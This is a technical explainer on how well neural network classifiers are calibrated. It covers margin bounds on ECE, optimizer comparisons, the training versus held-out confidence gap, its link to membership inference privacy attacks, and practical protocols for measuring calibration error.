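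If late training only multiplied the logits by a constant, temperature scaling could undo it exactly by dividing them by that constant. In practice, the direction of the weights also changes, so the correction is only approximate.

### What the margins imply about calibration error

The difference between training and held-out data also shows up in what one can prove about ECE. On a fitted training set, ECE is simply 1 minus mean confidence. Morosini and colleagues relate this quantity to the margins. For an example with correct class y, let

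S = Σ e^(−(z_y − zⱼ)), summed over all other classes j

Then 1 − p = S / (1 + S). The largest term in S is e^(−m), where m is the margin, and there are K − 1 terms for K classes. S therefore lies between e^(−m) and (K − 1)e^(−m). Writing Q for the average of e^(−m) over the training set, this leads to

Q / K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1) × Q

The cat photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has a margin of 1, so e^(−m) is 0.368. The bounds on 1 − p are 0.123 and 0.736, and its actual value is 0.335. The bounds are loose, with the upper bound 90 times the lower for ten classes and 9,900 times for a hundred. But both go to zero as the margins on a fitted training set grow, so training ECE must fall.

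The upper bound still holds on data with errors, but it may be useless. Every misclassified example has a negative margin and adds more than 1 to the sum behind Q. With ten classes, an error rate above 1/9 makes the bound exceed 1, which is already the maximum possible ECE. Further scaling loosens the bound even more. When a margin goes from −2 to −4, for example, its e^(−m) rises from 7.4 to 54.6. Test ECE may still be low, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

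### Curvature and the choice of optimizer

Morosini and colleagues derive a similar upper bound for curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends in its steepest direction as the weights change. The bound requires a limit on how strongly the weights can move the logits. In the two-class case, the curvature with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), which also goes to zero as p approaches 1. Both ECE and curvature, measured on a training set the model has fitted, should therefore go to zero at the end of training.

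ECE and curvature also moved together well before that point. The table gives their correlations during training for the small two-hidden-layer network from the previous section, averaged over four learning rates. Gradient descent uses the whole training set for each update, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses small batches. SAM searches for weights at which small changes hardly raise the loss, and AdamW adapts the step size for each weight.

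| Optimizer | Correlation on training data | Correlation on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

On test data, the link is very strong for three optimizers and almost absent for the other two. Muon's average correlation is negative, but its correlations varied so much between learning rates (a standard deviation of 0.28 on test data) that the sign means little.

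Morosini and colleagues attribute Muon's near-zero training ECE and high test ECE to margins that are very large at the training images but collapse when an image changes slightly. If so, new images that resemble the training images would not have such large margins. Curvature seems to matter less than the path training takes. SAM kept curvature lower than ordinary gradient descent did, but its training ECE peaked at a similar level. Muon's training ECE peaked much lower, even though Muon did not stay in low-curvature regions.

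They also compared four optimizers on a deeper network, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy.

| Optimizer | Training accuracy | Training ECE | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Test ECE divided by test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 100.0% | 0.000 | 75.2% | 0.081 | 0.33 |
| AdamW | 100.0% | 0.000 | 80.7% | 0.061 | 0.32 |
| Muon | 99.5% | 0.003 | 80.3% | 0.065 | 0.33 |
| SAM | 100.0% | 0.006 | 85.0% | 0.020 | 0.13 |

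The test figures come from the step with the best validation result. Training with cross-entropy reached that step well before the end of its 10,000 steps, so test ECE may have been higher by the end. Muon's test ECE is more than 20 times its training ECE, but SGD has a larger gap, with an even higher test ECE and a training ECE that rounds to zero. SAM has the highest training ECE of the four and by far the lowest test ECE, even relative to its smaller number of errors.

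## Does a wider confidence gap mean more overconfidence?

A network that trains on the same examples for long enough usually becomes more confident on them than on new data. This difference, the confidence gap, can be a sign of overconfidence, but it can also be a sign of good calibration, because a calibrated network should be less confident on new data if it is less accurate there.

### An identity for overconfidence

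Write A for accuracy and C for mean confidence. Overconfidence on held-out data is C(held-out) − A(held-out). Adding and subtracting the two training figures gives

C(held-out) − A(held-out) = [A(train) − A(held-out)] − [C(train) − C(held-out)] + [C(train) − A(train)]

or, in words,

held-out overconfidence = accuracy gap − confidence gap + (training confidence − training accuracy)

This equation holds for any classifier at any point in training, and a negative result means the network is underconfident. The confidence gap is subtracted, so a wider gap means *less* overconfidence if the other terms stay the same.

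On a fitted training set where confidence is also close to 100%, the last term is nearly zero, so overconfidence is the accuracy gap minus the confidence gap. Since training accuracy is 100%, the accuracy gap equals the held-out error rate. A network with 5% held-out error should therefore have a confidence gap of about 5 points, and a smaller gap means it is overconfident.

The table follows one invented training run, with all figures in percent or percentage points.

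| Stage | Training accuracy | Training confidence | Held-out accuracy | Held-out confidence | Accuracy gap | Confidence gap | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 90 | 89 | 89.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Late | 100 | 99.9 | 95 | 98 | 5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Limit | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

For the late stage, the identity gives 5 − 1.9 + (99.9 − 100) = 3.

Between the early and late stages, a widening confidence gap is a useful warning of overconfidence. The gap widens because confidence rises faster on the training examples than on new ones, so the training data no longer represent new data well. But the gap grows by only 1.2 points, while overconfidence grows by 2.7.

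After that, the gap is misleading. Training confidence can barely rise any further while held-out confidence is still climbing, so the gap narrows as overconfidence gets worse. When training confidence is 100% and held-out confidence reaches 99.3%, the gap is 0.7 points, the same as in the early stage, but overconfidence has grown from 0.3 points to 4.3.

The last row is the limit in which the network gives every prediction 100% confidence. Carrell and colleagues point out that if a network flexible enough to fit its training set were trained forever with cross-entropy, its test ECE would equal its test error.

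The gap is no better for comparing networks. Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and Llama3-8B on science questions. Mean confidence on held-out data could have been at most 85.9% for the ResNet and 98.6% for Llama3-8B. If both models were close to 100% confident on their training data and overconfident at every confidence level, the ResNet had a gap of about 14 points and was overconfident by about 9, while Llama3-8B had a gap of only 1.4 points and was overconfident by 17.

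### When a small gap is good news

A gap of zero is reassuring if accuracy also matches. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves a formal version of this for two-class problems. If a classifier's outputs and the labels are distributed almost identically on training and test data, its expected calibration error is almost the same on both. This condition is much stronger than equal mean confidence. In the last row of the table, the confidences match, but predictions made with 100% confidence are always right on the training data and right only 95% of the time on held-out data.

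The identity also helps explain a pattern that Carrell and colleagues found in several kinds of image network. Throughout training, the difference between test ECE and training ECE was no larger than the difference between test error and training error. They report that this usually holds but don't prove it. For mean overconfidence, we can see why it should hold. If training confidence equals training accuracy, overconfidence on held-out data equals the accuracy gap minus the confidence gap, so it can't exceed the accuracy gap as long as the network is at least as confident on training data as on held-out data.

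### True-class confidence has the same problem

True-class confidence does not necessarily solve this, even though a confident mistake leaves almost no probability on the correct class. Suppose two networks each have 90% held-out accuracy on a two-class problem, and both classify every training example correctly with a confidence of 1. On held-out data, one network always has a confidence of 0.9, so it is calibrated, while the other always has a confidence of 1.

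| | Calibrated network | Saturated network |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out confidence | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Confidence gap | 0.10 | 0 |
| Held-out true-class confidence | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 |
| Gap in true-class confidence | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.10 |

The calibrated network has the wider gap by either definition. In any two-class problem with accuracy a and constant confidence c, mean true-class confidence is ac + (1 − a)(1 − c). This rises with c whenever accuracy is above 50%, because higher confidence adds probability to the correct class more often than it removes it.

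Cross-entropy behaves differently. The calibrated network has a held-out loss of 0.325. If the other network had a confidence of 0.999 instead of 1, its loss would be 0.692, and the loss would grow without limit as confidence approached 1. So as a network becomes more overconfident, the difference between its training and held-out *loss* can widen while the difference in *confidence* narrows. (How to measure the gap in practice is the subject of the next section.)

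### Better calibration can expose the training set

A difference in confidence between training and new data also matters for privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has an example tries to find out whether the network trained on it. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical study, where learning that a person took part can reveal that they have the disease being studied.

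If a network is almost certain about everything, an attacker can learn little from its confidence about which examples it was trained on. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021) therefore argued in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* that overconfidence acts as a natural defence and that reducing it makes the training data easier to identify.

They tested this with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, then trained further on 8,232 images from Stanford Dogs, a collection of photographs of 120 breeds. In their simplest attack, the attacker guesses that an image comes from the training set if the network's confidence is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker uses other images to train a similar network, whose training images the attacker therefore knows.

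AUROC summarises how well such an attack works across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen training image receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

Hintersdorf and colleagues compared the standard network with four variants, each with one change: label smoothing, a Laplace approximation, temperature scaling with an extreme temperature of 10, or L2 regularization. The Laplace approximation lowers confidence by accounting for uncertainty about the last layer's weights, and L2 regularization penalises large weights during training. For all the networks except the Laplace variant, we can calculate mean test confidence from the averages they report for images on either side of an attack's decision. For the Laplace variant, we can calculate a range from ECE and accuracy.

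| Variant | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Mean test confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.48% | 59.69% | 25.09% | 85% | 78.12% |
| Label smoothing | 99.62% | 64.65% | 5.80% | 59% | 85.63% |
| Laplace approximation | 98.48% | 59.62% | 5.63% | 54–65% | 78.15% |
| Temperature of 10 | 98.48% | 59.69% | 51.03% | 9% | 69.80% |
| L2 regularization | 74.05% | 48.15% | 11.86% | 60% | 61.84% |

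Label smoothing turned overconfidence of about 25 points into underconfidence of about 5, but it also made training images easier to tell apart from unseen ones. At the thresholds the attackers chose, the attack on the standard network flagged 84% of training images and 39% of unseen ones as training images. With label smoothing, the figures were 82% and 24%. The attack improved because it mistook fewer unseen images for training images.

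Label smoothing almost certainly widened the confidence gap. For the standard network, the gap was at most about 15 points, since training confidence can't exceed 100%. Label smoothing trained the network towards a probability of about 0.90 for the correct class. If training confidence reached that level, the gap was about 31 points. Hintersdorf and colleagues also measured how far the confidences on unseen images would have to shift to match those on training images, and found that label smoothing doubled this distance.

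The two networks differ in test accuracy as well as calibration. But label smoothing reduced the accuracy gap from 38.8 to 35.0 points, which should normally make an attack harder, so the better test accuracy is unlikely to explain the higher AUROC.

*MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes it less likely still. The experiments applied very strong label smoothing to four architectures on six image datasets. The smoothing lowered average test accuracy on five of the datasets, but the best attack became more accurate on almost all six. On CIFAR-100, attack accuracy rose from 97.6% to 98.8%. However, the best of these attacks used the probabilities of all classes, not only the largest. He and colleagues suggest that label smoothing spreads probability more evenly over the wrong classes for training images than for unseen ones, which would give the attacker an additional clue.

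Better calibration doesn't always make training examples easier to identify. The Laplace approximation reduced ECE as much as label smoothing did, but it hardly changed AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so lowering them all without reordering them leaves it unchanged, even if the gap widens or narrows. Temperature scaling would have no effect on AUROC in a two-class problem. With 120 classes, it can change the order because confidence also depends on the logits beyond the top two.

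L2 regularization fits even less well with the trade-off between calibration and privacy that Hintersdorf and colleagues proposed. Compared with the standard network, it more than halved ECE and made the attack much weaker, although test accuracy fell by 11.5 points. Results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were similar. Label smoothing cut ECE from 24.02% to 13.33% and raised the attack's AUROC from 77.50% to 87.10%, while the Laplace approximation cut ECE to 8.65% and slightly lowered AUROC, to 75.26%. All of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences mean little, but the increases in AUROC with label smoothing are larger and appeared on both datasets.

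### Why other studies blame overconfidence

Much of the research on membership inference reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that overconfident networks leak more. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, derive an upper bound on an attacker's advantage that grows with a quantity they call relative calibration error. For one example, it is

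Δ = (mean true-class confidence of networks trained on the example − true probability) / true probability

The theory assumes that networks that did not train on the example assign it the true probability on average. The numerator of Δ is then the difference in average true-class confidence between networks that trained on the example and networks that didn't. For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and Δ is 0.2, the two averages are 0.6 and 0.5. Δ is therefore a rescaled confidence gap for a single example. The assumption that average confidence on unseen data is correct is compatible with the results for label smoothing, where the gap grew while calibration on unseen data improved.

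Jebreel and colleagues ran a more recent test with a stronger attack called LiRA. The attacker trains 256 networks, half with the example in question and half without it, and checks which group's true-class confidence on that example is more like the target network's. The table shows three of their CIFAR-10 setups. The last column gives the share of training images the attack identified while wrongly flagging one in a thousand unseen images. The confidences are exp(−loss), the geometric mean of true-class confidence, which gives extra weight to low values.

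| Setup | Test accuracy | Training confidence | Test confidence | Training images identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.63% | 99.7% | 79.7% | 10.27% |
| Stronger regularization | 94.09% | 87.4% | 77.6% | 2.72% |
| Stronger regularization and pretraining | 97.00% | 88.6% | 84.8% | 0.52% |

Stronger regularization, including more varied data augmentation, lowered training confidence by about 12 points and test confidence by only 2. The gap halved, the attack identified about a quarter as many training images, and test accuracy rose slightly. In the label smoothing experiment on Stanford Dogs, confidence fell much more on unseen images than it could have on training images. Lowering confidence can therefore help or hurt privacy, depending on whether it falls more on training images or on unseen ones.

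Across 41 setups, Jebreel and colleagues found that the attack generally worked better when the ratio of test loss to training loss was higher. There are exceptions, although they call the relationship monotonic. On CIFAR-100, pretraining raised the ratio from 1.50 to 1.84, while the share of identified training images fell from 3.10% to 2.37%. They measured loss and accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the networks that leaked less were also less overconfident on new data.

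*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) describes a defence that makes a network less confident on both training and test data, so that it behaves similarly on the two. Attacks identified 7.1 times as many training examples in networks trained with label smoothing as in networks trained with this defence. On Texas100, a dataset of hospital records, attacks identified 3.87% of training examples without any defence and 5.61% with label smoothing. *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) also found that label smoothing improved generalization while making attacks more successful, which is hard to explain if leakage comes only from overfitting.

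Label smoothing can also affect model inversion, a different kind of attack that tries to reconstruct typical examples of a class, such as a person's face. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) found that ordinary label smoothing made these reconstructions easier, while a negative smoothing factor made them harder.

### An average gap can hide exposed examples

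Even when the average confidence gap is small, an attacker may be able to identify some of the training data. Suppose a network is no more confident on 9,900 of its 10,000 training images than it would be if it had never trained on them, but is 60 percentage points more confident on the other 100. The average gap is only 0.6 points, yet an attacker could identify many of those 100 as training images. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, note that networks that generalize well can still leak information about a small part of their training data.

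The spread of the values matters too, because a small difference in averages is easy to detect if training examples all have nearly the same loss. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk in Membership Inference by Convex-Concave Loss*, modified the cross-entropy loss so that losses on the training data varied more. In one comparison, this cut an attack's advantage (the share of training examples it flags as training data minus the share of unseen examples it flags) from 29.67 to 18.40 percentage points without lowering test accuracy.

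For these reasons, researchers usually measure privacy risk by how many training examples an attack can identify with very few false alarms. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) notes that this measure also fits European data protection law, whose test is whether someone is "reasonably likely" to be able to single out a person.

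## How should the gap be measured?

When a network has nearly fitted its training data, the confidence gap may be only a point or two, so a small measurement error can hide it or reverse its sign. A common mistake is to take training confidence from the training log and held-out confidence from a separate evaluation. The two figures then come from different weights and different settings.

### A protocol

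1. Save the network's weights at one point in training, and use this checkpoint for both datasets.
2. Switch the network to evaluation mode, which turns off dropout and fixes the statistics used for normalization.
3. Turn off random augmentation, and prepare both datasets in the same way.
4. Run the training set and the held-out set through the network without updating the weights. Save the logits and the correct label for every example.
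5. Compute all statistics from the saved logits in 64-bit arithmetic.

Training logs usually show metrics averaged over an epoch, while the weights are still changing. According to the documentation of Keras, a deep learning library, the loss is generally higher in an epoch's first batches than in its last, as mgilson (2017) points out in *evaluating on training data gives different loss*. Suppose training confidence rises steadily from 90% to 94% during an epoch, and held-out confidence is 92% at the end. The logged average is then 92%, which implies a gap of zero, but the saved checkpoint has a gap of 2 points. This discrepancy matters most just after a learning rate cut, when confidence changes quickly.

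Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which usually lowers confidence. According to a reply in *Train_loss at training is much more than the actual train_loss*, a thread on the fast.ai library's forum, the logged training loss exceeds the loss in evaluation mode because of dropout and averaging over time. Random augmentation, such as cropping or mirroring images, also tends to lower training confidence. Dropout, averaging and augmentation all make the gap look too small. Anyone who trains with augmentation can record confidence on augmented training images separately, since the training loss is computed on those images.

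Batch normalization can bias the measured gap in either direction. In training mode, it rescales internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch, so confidence on one image depends on the other images in the batch. In common libraries, running held-out data in this mode also changes the network by updating its stored averages.

The logged loss isn't a safe substitute for confidence either, because it sometimes includes a penalty on large weights. If cross-entropy is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.05, using the total loss gives a geometric-mean true-class confidence of exp(−0.06) ≈ 0.942 instead of the correct exp(−0.01) ≈ 0.990.

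### Which figures to report

Measurements of the gap should include the number of examples, accuracy, mean confidence and mean true-class confidence for both the training and validation sets, with confidence defined the same way for each. Ghosh and colleagues compare true-class confidence on training data with predicted-class confidence on validation data, which makes the gap look smaller until training accuracy reaches 100%.

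Mean held-out confidence should also be reported separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Suppose two networks each have 90% accuracy and a mean confidence of 95%. One averages 95% whether it is right or wrong. The other averages 99% when it is right and 59% when it is wrong. Both are overconfident by 5 points, but only the second network's confidence helps a user find its mistakes.

The difference between mean training confidence and mean held-out confidence is the easiest statistic to interpret. Combined with the two accuracies, it gives overconfidence through the identity in the previous section. But increases and decreases in confidence can cancel out in the means. For example, if every training prediction has confidence 0.9, while half the held-out predictions have 0.8 and half have 1.0, both means are 0.9.

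Distances between whole distributions reveal such changes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, 0.5 in this example, is the largest difference at any confidence threshold between the shares of the two sets that fall below it. The Wasserstein distance, 0.1 here, is the average absolute difference between confidences at the same position after both sets are sorted by confidence. Neither distance uses the labels, so both are zero for a network that is 100% confident about everything.

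Another approach is to group both sets into the same confidence bins and compare accuracy within each bin. Comparing mean confidence within a shared bin tells us little, because the two means can't differ by more than the bin's width. (The next section looks at grouping training examples by validation bins.)

| Difference between training and held-out data | What it is good for | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
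| Mean confidence | finding an overall shift | shifts in opposite directions cancel |
| Accuracy within shared confidence bins | checking whether equal confidence means equal accuracy | ignores how many examples each bin holds |
| Distribution of confidence | finding changes in spread or shape | ignores whether predictions are right |
| Mean cross-entropy | finding confident mistakes | a few examples can dominate it |
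| Margin | following changes after confidence reaches 1 | does not measure calibration directly |

### Margins after confidence reaches 1

Because of the rounding described earlier, a confidence within about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 can't be told from 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. (This is half the limit that Prieto and colleagues give, because the computer rounds to the nearest number.)

In a two-class problem, margins of 17 and 30 both give a confidence of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly 0 in 32-bit precision, although the exact probabilities of the wrong class are about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. The margins still differ by 13 because they are calculated from the logits, not from the rounded probability. In 16-bit half precision, the problem occurs at much smaller margins, since any confidence above about 0.9998 rounds to 1.

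The small probabilities can be recovered from saved logits. If S is again the sum of e^(−(z_y − zⱼ)) over all classes j other than the correct class y, the missing probability is S / (1 + S) and the loss is ln(1 + S). Computers can store a tiny S accurately when it isn't added to 1, and most numerical libraries have a function, log1p, that computes ln(1 + S) without rounding S away.

It helps to report the median margin and a low percentile, such as the 5th, because an average could hide the few small or negative margins that can dominate Morosini and colleagues' bound on ECE.

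### Bins and the bias of ECE

Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same size. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, so their boundaries depend on the data. Equal-width bins work poorly late in training because most predictions fall into the top bin, and the few left in the other bins give noisy estimates.

Binning causes errors in two directions. Within a bin, overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel, which makes ECE too low. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can never increase calibration error if data are unlimited. On ImageNet, they estimated a recalibrated network's error at about 2% with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. (They used the root mean square difference, which gives large errors more weight than ECE does.)

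Chance variation raises ECE when data is limited. For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated network has a confidence of about 0.9 on all of 200 examples, sorted into ten bins of 20. Each bin should contain 18 correct predictions, but the actual number varies, so bin accuracy differs from 90% by about 5 points on average. The ECE is therefore about 5%, although the true calibration error is zero. With 5,000 examples in ten bins, the ECE is still about 1%.

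This upward bias doesn't occur on a fitted training set, where ECE is the same for any choice of bins. It affects only held-out ECE, so it can make the difference between held-out and training ECE look too large.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured the bias in calibration error estimates by simulating predictions with a known calibration error, using confidence distributions fitted to real networks. Equal-mass bins consistently gave less bias than equal-width bins. In a separate simulation with evenly spread confidences, reliably detecting a miscalibration of 2% required more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500 examples, the miscalibration had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably.

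A simple correction exists for the squared calibration error. For a bin with n predictions, mean confidence c and accuracy a, it replaces (c − a)² with

(c − a)² − a(1 − a) / (n − 1)

The result is then averaged over bins, each weighted by its share of predictions. For a bin with 100 predictions, a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.86, the squared difference is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0012, so chance could account for three quarters of the squared difference. Kumar and colleagues prove that with this correction, the number of examples needed for a given relative precision grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, rather than to the number of bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends the corrected version for testing whether a network is calibrated, because tests that use the uncorrected version reject calibrated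 networks too often.

For ordinary ECE, Kumar and colleagues treat each bin's accuracy a as the mean of a normal distribution with variance a(1 − a)/n, where n is the number of predictions in the bin. They draw new accuracies from this distribution, estimate how much the noise raises ECE, and subtract that amount. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with an integral, which is faster. However, if every prediction in a bin is correct, as is common in high-confidence bins late in training, the estimated variance is zero and the method makes no correction.

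Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data instead. They start with two bins with equal numbers of examples and add more as long as accuracy doesn't fall from one bin to the next. This method had the least bias for realistic networks, but the corrected estimator did better for perfectly calibrated ones. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) shows that for two-class problems, the number of bins that minimizes its bound on the total error grows with the cube root of the number of examples. The bound shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes eight times as many examples.

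Replacing bins with a smooth curve doesn't remove the upward bias, and *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) develops corrections for smooth-curve estimates. Another way to avoid bins is to measure how much recalibration lowers the loss, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) propose in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. If temperature scaling reduces held-out cross-entropy from 0.20 to 0.17, calibration error accounts for at least about 0.03 of the loss. It may account for more, because a single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration.

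### Sampling error

An accuracy measured on n independent examples has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). For 95% accuracy on 5,000 examples this is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 5,000) = 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points

so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.6 points either way. For mean confidence, divide the standard deviation of the confidences by √n.

Confidence and correctness come from the same examples, so the standard error of overconfidence should be calculated from the difference between them on each example. This difference is the confidence minus 1 if the prediction is correct, and just the confidence if it is wrong. The mean of the differences over n examples is the overconfidence, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error. For ECE, Kumar and colleagues use the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random samples drawn with replacement from the evaluation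 data.

These standard errors describe one trained network. A different random initialization or order of training examples would give different weights, so comparing training methods also requires several runs.

### Duplicates and reused validation data

If copies of training images appear in the held-out set, the network's confidence and accuracy on them will be much like those on training images, which shrinks both the confidence gap and the accuracy gap. If 10% of the held-out images give exactly the same results as training images, both gaps are 10% too small.

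*Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.25% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates or near-duplicates, mostly in the training set. On the 891 CIFAR-100 test images with a duplicate in the training set, a ResNet-110 had an error rate of 2.9%, against 26.1% on the whole test set. Without those images, its error rate would rise to about 28.4%. ImageNet has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an earlier count of 797 validation images that also occur in the training set, about 1.6% of the total. Keeping all images from one source, such as a patient or a photo session, in the same set helps prevent near-duplicates across sets.

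Calibration also looks better than it is when measured on the validation examples used to choose the checkpoint or fit the temperature. Kumar and colleagues therefore divided ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 20,000 for recalibration, 5,000 for choosing bins and 25,000 for measuring calibration error.

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, suggest randomly splitting the test set in half when less data is available. They fit the temperature on each half, evaluate it on the other, and average the results over five such splits.

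### A worked example

The table gives invented results for one checkpoint, with 45,000 training and 5,000 held-out examples.

| Measure | Training | Held-out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| Mean confidence | 99.8% | 98.25% | 1.55 points |
| Mean confidence when correct | 99.8% | 99% | 0.8 points |
| Mean confidence when wrong | no errors | 84% | – |
| Mean true-class confidence | 99.8% | 94.55% | 5.25 points |
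| Mean cross-entropy | 0.003 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| Median margin | 9.5 | 8.0 | 1.5 |

If a network is 95% accurate on held-out data, with mean confidence of 99% on correct predictions and 84% on wrong ones, its mean held-out confidence is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 84 = 98.25%, so it is overconfident by 3.25 percentage points. If the network gives the correct class an average probability of 10% when its prediction is wrong, mean true-class confidence is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 10 = 94.55%. If the average loss is 0.012 on correct predictions and 3.2 on wrong ones, the held-out loss is 0.95 × 0.012 + 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.171, and the wrong predictions account for 93% of it.

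Suppose the standard deviation is 0.065 for the held-out confidences and 0.194 for the differences between confidence and correctness. Dividing by √5,000 gives standard errors of 0.09 percentage points for the confidence gap and 0.27 for overconfidence. The training mean adds no sampling error because it covers the whole training set. The confidence gap and the overconfidence are both far larger than chance would explain.

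To find where the overconfidence lies, we can sort the held-out predictions into five equal-mass bins.

| Bin of 1,000 predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 91.50% | 79.0% | 12.50 points |
| Second | 99.82% | 97.0% | 2.82 points |
| Third | 99.95% | 99.3% | 0.65 points |
| Fourth | 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.19 points |
| Highest confidence | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.09 points |

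The five differences average 3.25 points, which is both the ECE and the overall overconfidence here. The root mean square calibration error is 5.74% before the bias correction and 5.70% after it, a small change because each bin holds 1,000 predictions. The lowest bin contains 210 of the 250 mistakes and accounts for more than three quarters of the ECE.

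## How well does the training set predict confidence on held-out data?

If training confidence reliably predicted held-out confidence, engineers could adjust a network's confidence on new data by monitoring only the training data. Ghosh and colleagues tested for this link by comparing groups of training and validation examples with similar confidence.

### Matching training examples to validation examples

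Ghosh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept 5,000 for validation. They sorted the validation images by confidence into 15 bins of about 333 images each. Throughout training, they tracked the average confidence of the validation images in each bin and the average true-class confidence of the corresponding training images.

They repeated this with three versions of focal loss, which multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the true-class confidence. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 3 or 5, examples with high p count for much less, so the network ends up less confident.

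Ghosh and colleagues mix two definitions of confidence here. This matters mainly early in training, because the two converge on training data as training accuracy approaches 100%.

Training images were assigned to bins in two ways. Common binning uses the boundaries of the validation bins. Independent binning sorts the training images separately into 15 bins of 3,000 images each, then compares the lowest training bin with the lowest validation bin, and so on.

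The choice of bin boundaries affects how similar the two sets look. Suppose the boundaries are 0.75 and 0.95. Three validation examples have confidences of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99, and six training examples have confidences of 0.70, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.999.

| Bin | Validation average | Training average, common binning | Training average, independent binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.60 | 0.70 (1 example) | 0.835 (2 examples) |
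| Middle | 0.90 | no examples | 0.990 (2 examples) |
| Highest | 0.99 | 0.990 (5 examples) | 0.999 (2 examples) |

Mean confidence is 94.1% on the training examples and 83.0% on the validation examples, but when both sets share the same bins, their confidence in the highest bin is nearly identical. The sets differ in how many training examples have moved into that bin, which the bin averages don't show. When each set is binned separately, the differences across the three bins average 11.1 percentage points, exactly the gap in mean confidence.

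With both kinds of binning, Ghosh and colleagues found that average confidence fell on the training images and the corresponding validation images as γ rose from 0 to 3 to 5. The boundaries of the independent bins, which they show for γ = 3, were very close for the two sets.

They also used common binning, with γ = 0 and 3 only, for three image networks (a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet) and for a convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on 20 topics. They report similar behaviour for the image networks. The 20 Newsgroups validation set has only 900 documents, or 60 per bin, so its averages are noisier.

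### How strong is the link?

When the training and validation sets share the same confidence bins, agreement between their averages is weak evidence, because two averages in the same bin can't differ by more than the bin's width. Only the wide bins at low confidence leave much room for disagreement, and few training examples have confidence that low late in training. When a bin contains no training examples, the plots show the training average dropping to zero, as in the highest bin on CIFAR-10.

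The shared response of training and validation confidence to γ is more convincing than their shared rise within a single run, which happens because the logits grow. Changing γ intervenes only on the training examples, yet validation confidence moved in the same direction as training confidence. On CIFAR-10 this also held with independent binning, which doesn't force the averages to be close.

From this, we can predict that a change in the loss that lowers training confidence will probably lower validation confidence too, but not by how much. Ghosh and colleagues expect the effect to carry over "even if loosely", and they present plots rather than correlations or prediction errors. In a later experiment with a loss that relies on this link, they found that validation confidence in the lowest bin could be close to validation accuracy while training confidence was still far from that accuracy.

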